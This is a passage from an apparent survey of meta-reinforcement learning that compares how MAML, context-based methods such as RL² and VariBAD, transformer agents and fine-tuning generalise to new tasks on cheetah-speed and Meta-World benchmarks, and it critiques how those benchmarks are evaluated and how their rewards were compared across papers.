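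All these figures come from a single graph in Melo's *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022). TrMRL, the method Melo proposed, scored −100. Its policy is built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and adapts at test time by attending to its recent experience while its weights stay fixed. The agents trained at target speeds between 0 and 3, and Melo tested them on 20 speeds between 3 and 4. They adapted using a few consecutive episodes, and the curves average three random seeds. PEARL, which is also context-based, had been the best method on ordinary running tasks but did poorly at these higher speeds.

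For comparison, the next table gives the scores of cheetahs that do not adapt. It assumes the usual 200-step episodes and ignores the time needed to speed up and any penalty for effort.

| Behaviour | Average return, targets 0 to 3 | Average return, targets 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | −300 | −700 |
| Always runs at 1.0 | −167 | −500 |
| Always runs at 1.5 | −150 | −400 |
| Matches any target up to 3, never runs faster | 0 | −100 |
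| MAML, as the survey reports it | about −150 | −400 to −500 |
| TrMRL, as the survey reports it | about −25 | about −100 |

MAML scores about the same as a cheetah that always runs at a middling speed, both inside and outside the training range. Its adaptation apparently failed even on tasks within that range, so the −500 is weak evidence about extrapolation. TrMRL's −100 is what a cheetah would earn by running at 3, the fastest speed it had practised, whatever the target. That is a sensible response to an unfamiliar target, but an agent could do it without having learned anything about speeds above 3.

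The amount of data also favours the context-based methods. Melo's standard adaptation test lasts six episodes, whereas Finn and colleagues used 20 episodes for a single gradient step. The consistency argument is that gradient descent will eventually learn any task, so it can't be used to predict performance after only six episodes.

### Thousands of episodes

Xiong and colleagues gave agents far more time to adapt. In their cheetah experiment, they divided target speeds from −3 to 3 into six intervals of width 1, with negative speeds meaning running backwards. An agent trained on one interval and then adapted to a single task from another for up to 2 million time steps, or 10,000 episodes.

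The outcome was measured with a *consistency score*, which is 0 if the meta-trained agent ends up no better than an untrained network and 1 if it does as well as a network trained from random weights on the new task with the same budget. For example, if the untrained network earns −500 and training from scratch reaches −100, a meta-trained agent that reaches −140 scores 360/400, or 0.9.

The next table gives scores averaged over all pairs in which the training and test ranges differ. "Fixed" means the context-based method adapts only through its memory or task estimate, as its designers intended. "Continued" means all its weights also keep training on the new task.

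| Method | Navigation | Navigation, sparse reward | Cheetah speed | Cheetah, speed to direction | Cheetah to ant and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for gradient-based adaptation (time steps) | 2 million | 5 million | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², continued | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
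| VariBAD, fixed | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, continued | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With this much data, MAML clearly beats the fixed context-based methods on everything except sparse navigation. On ordinary navigation, the fixed methods do worse than an untrained network because they go straight to the part of the circle where the training goals were. But most of MAML's advantage disappears when the context-based methods also continue training. VariBAD then matches or beats MAML on four of the five problems, and MAML is ahead only in the transfer between cheetah and ant, which have different bodies.

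That last transfer worked much better from ant to cheetah than the other way round. The ant has more inputs and joints, so Xiong and colleagues padded the cheetah's inputs with zeros. A network trained only on the cheetah has never used the extra inputs.

A score near 1 means only that the agent did as well as it would have done with no meta-training. Each method is compared with its own from-scratch run, so a method with a weak from-scratch run can score well without a high return. To measure whether meta-training saves data, Xiong and colleagues use a *consistency rate*, which is the time that training from scratch takes to come within 2% of its peak, divided by the time the meta-trained agent takes to do the same. If training from scratch takes 1 million time steps and the meta-trained agent takes 250,000, the rate is 4. A rate below 1 means that meta-training slowed the agent down.

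In navigation with ordinary rewards, MAML was faster than training from scratch for some pairs of ranges and slower for others, while the continued context-based methods were slower for most pairs. In the cheetah experiments, as a rough rule, meta-training saves time when the middle of the new speed range is closer to the middle of the old one than to zero, where an untrained agent starts. An agent trained at speeds from 1 to 2 should learn speeds from 2 to 3 faster than an untrained agent would. An agent trained at 2 to 3 should learn 0 to 1 more slowly than an untrained agent, because it first has to unlearn running fast.

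The rate alone can mislead. In sparse navigation, MAML's rates were very high because, as described earlier, it settled at once on a policy that never found the goal. The continued context-based methods sometimes escaped this failure, which Xiong and colleagues attribute largely to a side effect of continued updates. Unlike MAML, VariBAD has a task estimator and value function that keep updating even when every reward is zero, and these updates change the policy's behaviour, sometimes in the right direction.

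Xiong and colleagues also continued outer-loop training on tasks from the new range, then tested the agents on other tasks from that range. VariBAD scored between 0.66 and 1.06 on the five problems, while MAML scored between −0.02 and 0.80. MAML scored lower than VariBAD on all five and lower than RL² on all but the transfer between cheetah and ant.

VariBAD's performance dipped on some tasks within its training range when training continued, especially in sparse navigation. An agent would therefore need a way to tell when it has left that range, which these methods do not provide.

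### Extrapolating from one or two episodes

Mendonca and colleagues tried to get the benefits of continued training from very little new data. Their method, MIER, adapts a model to the new task, uses it to relabel old experience, and keeps training the policy on that experience. They tested it on both new rewards and new dynamics.

| Test | Training tasks | Test tasks | Adaptation data (time steps) |
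|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah speed, medium | 0 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 3 | 200 |
| Cheetah speed, hard | 0 to 1.5 | 2.5 to 3 | 200 |
| Ant direction | three quarters of the circle | the remaining quarter | 400 |
| Cheetah, reversed joints | three of the first five joints | the sixth joint and two others | 400 |
| Ant, reversed joints | four of the first seven joints | the eighth joint and three others | 400 |

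When a joint is reversed, a command to push it forwards moves it backwards. The agents were trained with other joints reversed, but never the last one. They adapted using one or two episodes of data.

MIER beat MAML and PEARL on every test, by a large margin on the ant direction test. On the medium cheetah test it tied with MQL, a context-based method that reweights old experience instead of relabelling it. Without the relabelling stage, MIER did worse on every test, and on the ant with reversed joints it did no better than PEARL. The gain therefore seems to come partly from continued training, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but MIER gets most of its training data by reusing old episodes. All the methods got worse as the test tasks moved further from the training range.

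The comparison disadvantages MAML much more than it first appears. Every method trained on the same number of time steps, 1.5 million for most tests and 2.5 million for the ant with reversed joints. At the batch sizes in Finn and colleagues' cheetah experiment, one round of MAML's outer loop uses up to 320,000 steps, so 1.5 million would cover about five of the 500 rounds. An initialisation that has barely started to train can't be expected to extrapolate. The result shows that MIER learns from less data, which matters in practice, but it is weak evidence of how a fully trained MAML policy behaves outside its training range.

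### A gap in the range, or beyond its edge

A test task can also lie in a gap in the middle of the training range. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares this case with tasks beyond the range, using two robot-arm jobs from Meta-World (reaching a point and pushing an object). In the "gap" test, agents trained on goals in the outer part of the space and were tested on goals in the inner part. The "beyond" test swapped the two regions. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

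| Method | Reach, same range | Reach, gap | Reach, beyond | Push, same range | Push, gap | Push, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 97 | 56 | 48 | 94 | 78 | 55 |
| RL² | 95 | 86 | 73 | 98 | 79 | 38 |
| VariBAD | 73 | 82 | 82 | 88 | 83 | 65 |
| PEARL | 48 | 52 | 48 | 61 | 79 | 55 |
| MIER | 61 | 62 | 65 | 59 | 45 | 61 |
| Task-aware virtual training | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 92 |

Unlike Melo's MAML, this MAML agent had learned its training range well after 100 million time steps, so its fall from 97% to 48% on reaching is a failure to generalise, as is the smaller fall within the gap. RL² falls similarly on pushing, from 98% to 38%. Averaged over the four shifted tests, VariBAD succeeds 78% of the time, RL² 69%, and MAML, PEARL and MIER all 58% or 59%, so the context-based methods differ from one another as much as from MAML.

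MIER's scores hardly change with the shift, but it succeeds only about 60% of the time in the original range, so the small gap looks more like underfitting than robustness. The experimental setup may explain part of this, since Kim and colleagues ran the rival methods with published code and default settings but set several of their own method's hyperparameters separately for different environments.

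Kim and colleagues' method is context-based and adds invented tasks to the training set. It encodes each training task as a list of numbers and trains the encoder so that the distance between two codes matches how much the tasks' rewards and next states differ. Mixing the codes gives a *virtual task*, for which a learned model generates rewards and next states. The mixing weights may be negative or larger than 1. With training speeds of 1 and 2 and their settings, the virtual speeds would run from 0.5 to 2.5 if the codes varied linearly with speed.

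On the cheetah, training speeds were below 0.5 or between 3 and 3.5, and test speeds were between 0.75 and 2.75. The method performed nearly as well as an agent that had also trained on the test speeds. It worked similarly well on a walking robot whose body mass varied. All these tests vary a parameter such as speed or mass, so a mixture of two tasks is itself a meaningful task. This is less obvious for tasks that differ in kind, such as pushing a puck and opening a drawer.

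### Two tests from 2026

*Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Differentiable MPC* (Elfeki, Zuliani and colleagues, 2026) tests MAML on a real motorised plate that tilts to roll a ball along a set path. The controller uses *model predictive control*, which means that at every step it plans 20 steps ahead with a physics model, carries out the first action and plans again. MAML learned starting values for the 15 numbers that determine how heavily the planner penalises errors and large tilts. Training used two paths, a circle and a square, and each adaptation step used one 25-second run.

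On the circle, MAML's tracking cost after one gradient step was 34.3, compared with 32.1 for parameters tuned only for the circle and 42.4 for parameters tuned only for the square. On the square, MAML's cost was 43.7, compared with 37.8 for parameters tuned there and 46.1 for parameters tuned on the circle. The standard deviations are between 4.5 and 7, so MAML's small advantage over the circle-tuned parameters on the square is within the noise.

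On an unseen figure-eight, tuning from MAML's starting values gave a lower cost throughout than tuning from the original values. However, the original values had not been tuned, and starting from the values tuned on the circle would have been a harder test. The shift is also mild for this kind of controller, because it receives the new path as an input and already has a physics model that applies to it, whereas the cheetah has to infer its target speed from rewards. Further tuning still reduced the cost by more than 20% on each path.

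Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, trained agents on five versions of a simulated computer network and tested them on a sixth. The versions had the same structure and differed only in the numerical addresses of their machines, which should not matter. Agents whose internal representation depended on the addresses failed on the sixth version. Gradient-based meta-learning, for which the paper covers both MAML and Reptile, recovered only part of the lost performance, although the meta-learning agents were the only ones allowed to update their weights at test time. An agent whose representation left out the addresses transferred substantially better, and agents based on pretrained language models had the highest success rate.

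As with the coloured lights in the earlier cheetah example, a policy can memorise the addresses because there are only five versions, and a few gradient steps do not undo this memorisation. Assigning new addresses at random in every round of training would deal with the cause more directly, as it would with the lights.

### Training for harder or shifted tasks

All the MAML policies so far were trained to do well on average over the training tasks. A *robust* objective gives more weight to the tasks on which the learner does badly. The most extreme version minimises the loss after adaptation on the single worst training task. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai proposed this version for MAML in a second 2020 paper, *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*.

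In the two-task example with one weight, MAML settles at θ = 1, where the loss after one step is 0.28 on the slow task and 0.84 on the fast one. The worst-case objective moves the initialisation to θ = 1.46, where both losses are 0.60. This lowers the worst loss by 29% but raises the average from 0.56 to 0.60, so performance on ordinary tasks is worse.

The robust initialisation has an average loss of 0.60 however often each of the two tasks comes up at test time. MAML's average loss rises to 0.79 if 90% of the test tasks are fast, but falls to 0.34 if 90% are slow, in which case the robust initialisation is the worse choice.

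This protection covers new mixtures of the training tasks but not tasks outside them. On a new task where learning is as slow as on the slow training task but the best weight is 8, the robust initialisation has a loss of 12.0 after one step, against 13.8 for MAML. If the best weight is −4 instead, the robust initialisation does worse, with a loss of 8.4 against 7.0. The worst-case objective moved θ towards the fast task, so it helps only with new tasks that lie in that direction.

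Training for the single worst task can also let one impossible task dominate. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) instead maximises the average return over the worst fraction of tasks. If that fraction is 10% and each round uses 40 target speeds, only the four worst speeds would count, and the episodes from the other 36 would be wasted. The paper's algorithm avoids this by sampling hard tasks more often.

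The degree of robustness is difficult to choose in advance because the size of the shift is unknown. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) therefore train a family of policies, each for a different size of shift, and choose among them at test time. They choose by *Thompson sampling*, which tries each policy with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. This takes up to 250 *meta-episodes*, each a complete attempt at one task, including the adaptation episodes.

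Ajay and colleagues compared their method with RL², VariBAD and HyperX, a version of VariBAD with extra exploration, after fine-tuning each of these for the same 250 meta-episodes. Their method did better both when the test distribution favoured rare training tasks and when it contained tasks from outside the training range. Its performance fell as the shift grew, but more slowly than that of the others. The other three methods are all context-based, so the result does not show how much a robust objective would add to MAML. Their method also needs a steady supply of tasks from the shifted distribution, which a robot that meets one unfamiliar task does not have.

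## Benchmarks with new kinds of task, and the comparison with fine-tuning

The two hardest tests in Meta-World change the kind of task, whereas most of the tests so far changed a number, such as a target speed or a goal position. In ML10, a simulated robot arm trains on ten tasks, including opening a door, closing a drawer, pressing a button and sweeping a puck off the table. It then has to learn five others: closing a door, opening a drawer, pulling a lever, placing a puck on a shelf and sweeping a puck into a hole. ML45 has 45 training tasks and also holds out five, including closing a box and locking a door. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks. The agent is not told which task it faces, so it has to work this out from experience.

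In the Meta-World experiments, MAML ran ten episodes of 500 steps on each new ML10 task, or 20 episodes on ML45, and then took one gradient step. The 2021 version of the paper gives these success rates over ten random seeds. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | ML10 training | ML10 test | Gap | ML45 training | ML45 test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 12.8 | 40.7% | 39.9% | 0.8 |
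| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 51.1 | 70% | 33.3% | 36.7 |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13% | 10.2 | 14.5% | 22% | −7.5 |

The paper's body text swaps the ML10 test scores of MAML and RL², but its table and a figure caption both give the values shown here.

### What the gaps mean

RL² learned its training tasks well but failed to generalise to the new ones. It is less clear whether this is overfitting, because the test tasks are new in kind and training on ten tasks may not teach what they require. A score on the training tasks with new object positions would help to separate the two explanations, but the table doesn't include one.

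MAML underfits, failing more than half the time even on its training tasks. Its gap of 0.8 points between training and test tasks on ML45 would, taken alone, look like excellent generalisation. PEARL's gap on ML45 is negative, probably because the five test tasks happen to be easier for it than the average training task. A gap between two different sets of tasks always includes some difference in difficulty.

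It is unclear whether fitting the training tasks better would help MAML on new ones. On ML10, RL² had almost twice MAML's success rate on the training tasks, but its success rate on the test tasks was only 4.2 percentage points higher. ML10 has five test tasks, so RL² would have the same lead if it did 21 points better on one of them and no better on the other four.

MAML may underfit partly because learning many tasks at once is harder than learning them one at a time. PPO solved most of the 50 tasks when trained on each separately, but on a similar set of ten tasks learned together, an ordinary PPO policy that was told which task it was doing had a success rate of only 30.5%. RL² also trains with PPO, so the optimiser cannot be the whole explanation. Network size may matter too. By a rough count from the published settings, the recurrent layer in RL² has about ten times as many weights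 as MAML's policy.

The inner step size is another possible cause. The published settings list 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for the cheetah in 2017. Meta-World's larger rewards produce larger gradients, but probably not a thousand times larger. As the two-task example showed, MAML with a very small inner step is nearly the same as joint training. Scores before adaptation would show whether the gradient step had any effect, but the table does not include them.

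There is some indirect evidence that much of the ML10 test score needs no adaptation. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. After training on the ML10 jobs, MuZero succeeded on 26.5% of attempts at the new jobs without any adaptation, five points below MAML after its gradient step. On ML45 it succeeded on 17.7%, far below MAML's 39.9%. The comparison is loose because MuZero learned from camera images with about an eighth of MAML's training data, but it shows that a 30% success rate on "new" jobs is not in itself a sign of fast learning.

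The 2021 scores are also likely to be too high, because they average each job's *maximum* success rate, which favors lucky evaluations. If a policy always has a 20% chance of success and researchers evaluate it 100 times during training with ten episodes each, its best score will be about 55% on average. The bias is smaller for jobs that an agent nearly always completes, so the true gap for RL² may be wider than 51 points.

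### Which jobs transfer

In the small MAML run from *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, the average over the five test tasks was 13.2%. The agent scored 42% on closing a door, 20% on sweeping into a hole, 4% on opening a drawer and zero on the other two. The paper attributes the successes to mechanical similarity, since the agent had reached 80% on opening a door and 25% on sweeping in training.

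Drawers are a counterexample. The agent closed drawers 55% of the time in training but opened them only 4% of the time at test. A plausible reason is that a push can close a door or a drawer, whereas opening a drawer requires getting hold of the handle and pulling. If so, the agent reused a movement it had already learned, and similarity between movements mattered more than similarity between objects.

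The run is weak evidence about MAML in general. It used eight of the ten training tasks, episodes of 150 steps instead of 500, and at most about 18 million time steps of training, whereas Yu and colleagues used about 400 million. An agent that reaches for the right place but runs out of time counts as a failure.

### Rewards that changed between papers

Many published Meta-World scores are not comparable. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, traced the problem to the reward functions, which the benchmark's maintainers had replaced without documenting the change. In the pick-and-place task, a step could earn about 1,200 under the original rewards once the arm succeeded, whereas the newer rewards range from 0 to 10 in every task. Researchers continued to quote each other's scores even when they had used different versions of the rewards.

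The problem is clearest in multi-task learning, where an agent trains and tests on the same ten tasks. One published comparison had included three methods that each divide a network between tasks differently. McLean and colleagues reran all three with both sets of rewards.

| Method | Published success | Rerun, old rewards | Rerun, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
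| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

Soft Modularization scores slightly higher than the other two methods when all three use the same rewards. It had looked much worse than the others, but its published score matches its result with the old rewards, while their published scores are closer to their results with the new rewards.

MAML scores about the same with the old and new rewards, but RL² does much worse with the old ones. RL² receives the reward as an input to its network, and an input that can jump from below zero to 1,200 makes training difficult. MAML's policy doesn't take the reward as an input. The rewards affect it only through the policy gradient, after the algorithm has subtracted a baseline that it refits to each batch of episodes. So MAML beats RL² on the old rewards but not on the new ones, and neither result is much evidence about whether gradient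 steps or a recurrent memory adapt better.

McLean and colleagues also tightened the evaluation. They trained ten seeds of each method, gave the agent ten adaptation episodes on each new job and then ran three episodes for every goal position. They report the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the results so that one lucky or failed run has little effect. With the new rewards, MAML and RL² did not differ significantly on either ML10 or ML45. The 4.2-point lead for RL² in the 2021 table should therefore carry little weight, although a test with five held-out jobs could easily miss a moderate difference between the methods.

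They also added an intermediate set with 25 training jobs, and MAML scored about the same with 10, 25 or 45. More varied training tasks usually reduce overfitting, so one would expect scores to rise if that were the problem. The result fits underfitting better, because a policy that has not mastered ten jobs gains little from 35 more. However, ML10 and ML45 hold out different jobs, so harder test jobs could hide a benefit from extra training jobs.

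### Pretraining, then fine-tuning

Multi-task pretraining with fine-tuning performed poorly in Finn and colleagues' 2017 experiments because the tasks conflicted with one another. This baseline is much stronger when tasks don't conflict.

Anand and colleagues trained their pretrained agents for another 10 million steps on the Meta-World test tasks. MuZero then succeeded 94.1% of the time on ML10 and 76.7% on ML45, compared with 31.6% and 39.9% for MAML. Anand and colleagues point out that the data budgets differ. MAML used 5,000 steps on each of the five ML10 test tasks, or 25,000 in total, so MuZero had at least 400 times as much data. Some later papers cite the result as evidence that fine-tuning beats meta-learning, but Anand and colleagues do not claim this.

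The fairer comparison in their paper is with the same agent trained from scratch on the test tasks. The pretrained agent learned only somewhat faster, which they call weak positive transfer. They suggest, among other explanations, that the agent still has to discover what earns a reward in the new task, even if it already knows how the arm and the objects move. They think meta-learners may have an advantage here because they learn how to explore.

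Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) make the main case for fine-tuning in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They argue that meta-reinforcement learning had mostly been tested on variations of one task, and they compare it with plain pretraining on three benchmarks that use camera or screen images. These are Coinrun, a video game that Alver and Precup also used; RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks that reward the agent only for success; and a collection of Atari video games.

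| Benchmark | Training tasks | Test tasks | Data on each new task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 new levels | 2 million steps | Fine-tuning beat Reptile; RL² did not improve |
| RLBench | 10 jobs | 1 held-out job, repeated for 5 different jobs | Practice, with 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations | Fine-tuning matched Reptile; both far ahead of PEARL |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 new games | 100,000 steps | Results varied by game; training from scratch was competitive |

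On Coinrun, the advantage of pretraining over training from scratch grew with the number of training levels. On RLBench, an agent that starts from random weights needs demonstrations because it rarely finds a reward by chance, but pretrained agents did nearly as well with no demonstrations as with two. Atari games have so little in common that training on ten of them with Reptile sped up learning on Assault but slowed it on Ms Pacman and Beam Rider, compared with training from scratch.

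Mandi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does as well as meta-learning or better when the new tasks are truly different from the training tasks, and that it takes less compute. Their evidence supports this for the methods and budgets they tested. Coinrun differs from the other two benchmarks because its new levels are drawn from the training distribution and are not a new kind of task. It is also the only one of the three where fine-tuning clearly beat Reptile.

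### Does the result apply to MAML?

They tested Reptile instead of MAML because it is easier to implement and had matched MAML in supervised and imitation learning. Reptile moves the initialisation towards the weights that ordinary training reaches on each task. The substitution is harder to defend in reinforcement learning, where Nichol and colleagues had only negative results with Reptile. Reptile also stayed closer to joint training than MAML did in the two-task example, so if it does no better than joint training, that may be because the two methods are so similar.

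The second difference is the amount of data. Finn and colleagues trained the cheetah to adapt with one gradient step on up to 4,000 time steps. On Coinrun, Mandi and colleagues allowed 2 million, 500 times as many. Their PPO collects 65,536 steps before its first policy update, about 16 times the most that MAML used to adapt on the cheetah.

Longer fine-tuning favours simple pretraining, because the starting point matters less as training goes on. In the two-task example, the summed loss after one step is 2.625 from the joint-training solution and 1.125 from MAML's. After five steps it is 0.25 and 0.03, and after 20 steps both are below 0.0001. MAML's loss is still lower, but the difference is too small to justify the extra computation. Policies can get stuck in ways that this example cannot, so a good starting point might matter for longer. Even so, a tie after 2 million steps is weak evidence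 about which method is ahead after 4,000.

The third and probably most important difference is that Mandi and colleagues assume a single observation is enough to identify the task. For example, the agent can tell from one screen whether it is playing Pong or Breakout. One policy can therefore, in principle, solve all the training tasks without any adaptation data, which is the condition for memorisation overfitting. Being able to identify the task from one observation also removes the conflict that made pretraining fail in 2017.

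PEARL's results on RLBench fit this account. It started at about the same success rate as the other pretrained agents but did not improve, however much experience it collected on the new task. Mandi and colleagues suggest that PEARL never learned to use its stored experience because the training tasks look so different that it could recognise them by sight. A MAML policy could learn the same shortcut, although its gradient steps would still change its weights.

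The 2017 and 2022 results don't contradict each other. Pretraining fails when the tasks look identical but require opposite actions, and it does well when the agent can tell from its observations which task it faces. Meta-World lies between these cases. A drawer doesn't look like a window, but Yu and colleagues note that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look nearly the same when the objects are in certain positions. Mandi and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which joint training followed by fine-tuning matched meta-learning on standard variations of one task, so pretraining may not always fail when tasks conflict.

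Settling whether MAML beats fine-tuning would require training MAML and a joint policy on ML10 with the same network, optimiser and total data, then plotting their success on new tasks from a few thousand steps to several million. Neither Anand's group nor Mandi's ran that experiment. Collins and colleagues' results on images suggest that MAML might do better when there is very little data and the training tasks differ a lot in how fast they can be learned. I'd guess that any advantage would disappear well before 2 million steps.

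### Larger memories

Researchers working on context-based adaptation have mostly replaced the recurrent network in RL² with models that remember more. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (Shala, Biedenkapp and Grabocka, 2024) describes an agent with two transformers. One summarises a short sequence of steps from each of the last 25 episodes, and the other compares the 25 summaries. With the same 50 million steps, the agent learned the training tasks better than any of the methods it was compared with, succeeding more than 80% of the time on ML10 and more than 60% on ML45.

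The transformer scored about 35% and 40% on the held-out tasks, almost exactly matching the best test scores in the 2021 table, which RL² and MAML had reached with about eight times as much training data. So it reduced the training data needed but barely changed performance on new kinds of task. No method exceeded 12% on placing an object on a shelf, while success on closing a door reached about 60%.

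Newer architectures do not always beat MAML either. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranks seven methods on each of the five ML10 test tasks throughout training. MAML has the best average rank, at 2.25. The paper's own method is second at 2.50, and RL² (3.10) and two transformer agents, TrMRL (3.32) and AMAGO (3.51), rank lower. Ranks do not measure the size of a lead, and on the shelf task five of the seven methods have the same rank of 1.43, presumably because none of them could do it.

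*METTA*, published in October 2026, reports success above 50% on the held-out jobs, the highest recent score for a reinforcement learner with a small budget. The agent's memory is a small network. At every time step, a gradient step changes the memory's weights so that it better predicts one encoding of the latest experience from another. The outer loop learns the memory's starting weights by differentiating through those steps, much as MAML learns an initialisation. The rest of the agent stays fixed during a test, and the inner loss does not measure reward.

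An ablation in the same paper suggests that the gradient updates to the agent's memory do not explain its result on new tasks, because it did about as well on ML10 with them switched off. But the updates mattered a great deal in a maze with a single reward, and when the arm had to push a puck to a hidden goal. On ML10 the agent can see the goal, so it only has to recognise the kind of task. The improvement there probably comes from better training on the ten practice tasks, or from the summaries of earlier episodes that the agent also keeps.

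The score is also hard to compare with the others because the goal was visible, whereas McLean and colleagues describe it as hidden in Meta-World's meta-learning tests. The next table lists the main results and the conditions that differ.

| Agent | Experience of each new job | Other conditions | ML10 test | ML45 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML (Yu and colleagues) | 10 or 20 episodes | Maximum over training | 31.6% | 39.9% |
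| RL² (Yu and colleagues) | 10 episodes | Maximum over training | 35.8% | 33.3% |
| Two transformers (Shala and colleagues) | Memory of 25 episodes | 50 million training steps | about 35% | about 40% |
| METTA | 25 episodes | Goal visible | over 50% | over 50% |
| MuZero (Anand and colleagues) | None | Camera images | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero, fine-tuned | 10 million steps in total | Camera images | 94.1% | 76.7% |

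Imitation learning gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty is exploration, because an agent that learns from demonstrations doesn't have to find the reward itself. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 87.2% success on the ML10 training tasks and 56.8% on the new ones after few-shot fine-tuning. On ML45 the figures are 79.1% and 37.5%. Demonstrations evidently help, but success is still roughly 30 to 40 points lower on the new tasks, so exploration can't be the only difficulty.

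### Broader training

Ten or even 45 kinds of training task may be too few. McLean and colleagues see a gap between benchmarks that vary a single kind of task, which current methods handle fairly well, and ML10 and ML45, which test agents on new kinds of task after training on only a few. They would like benchmarks that fill this gap. They also note that AMAGO-2, a 2024 transformer agent, made its gains on other benchmarks and was tested on the version of Meta-World with one kind of task instead of on ML10 or ML45. AMAGO-2 treats value estimation as classification, choosing among ranges of possible returns, which stops tasks with large rewards from dominating the training loss, a problem the old Meta-World rewards caused.

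DeepMind instead enlarged the set of tasks, training its Adaptive Agent, a transformer with a long memory, on a huge space of generated 3D games. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that the agent learned held-out games within minutes, about as fast as people. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* presents the agent as the end point of the line of memory-based methods that began with RL². The survey credits the scale to distillation, in which a new network first learns to imitate an earlier one, and to an automated curriculum, which keeps choosing tasks at a useful level of difficulty. The agent's success is evidence for broad training and a large memory, but it is not evidence about MAML, because the agent's weights stay fixed while it adapts.
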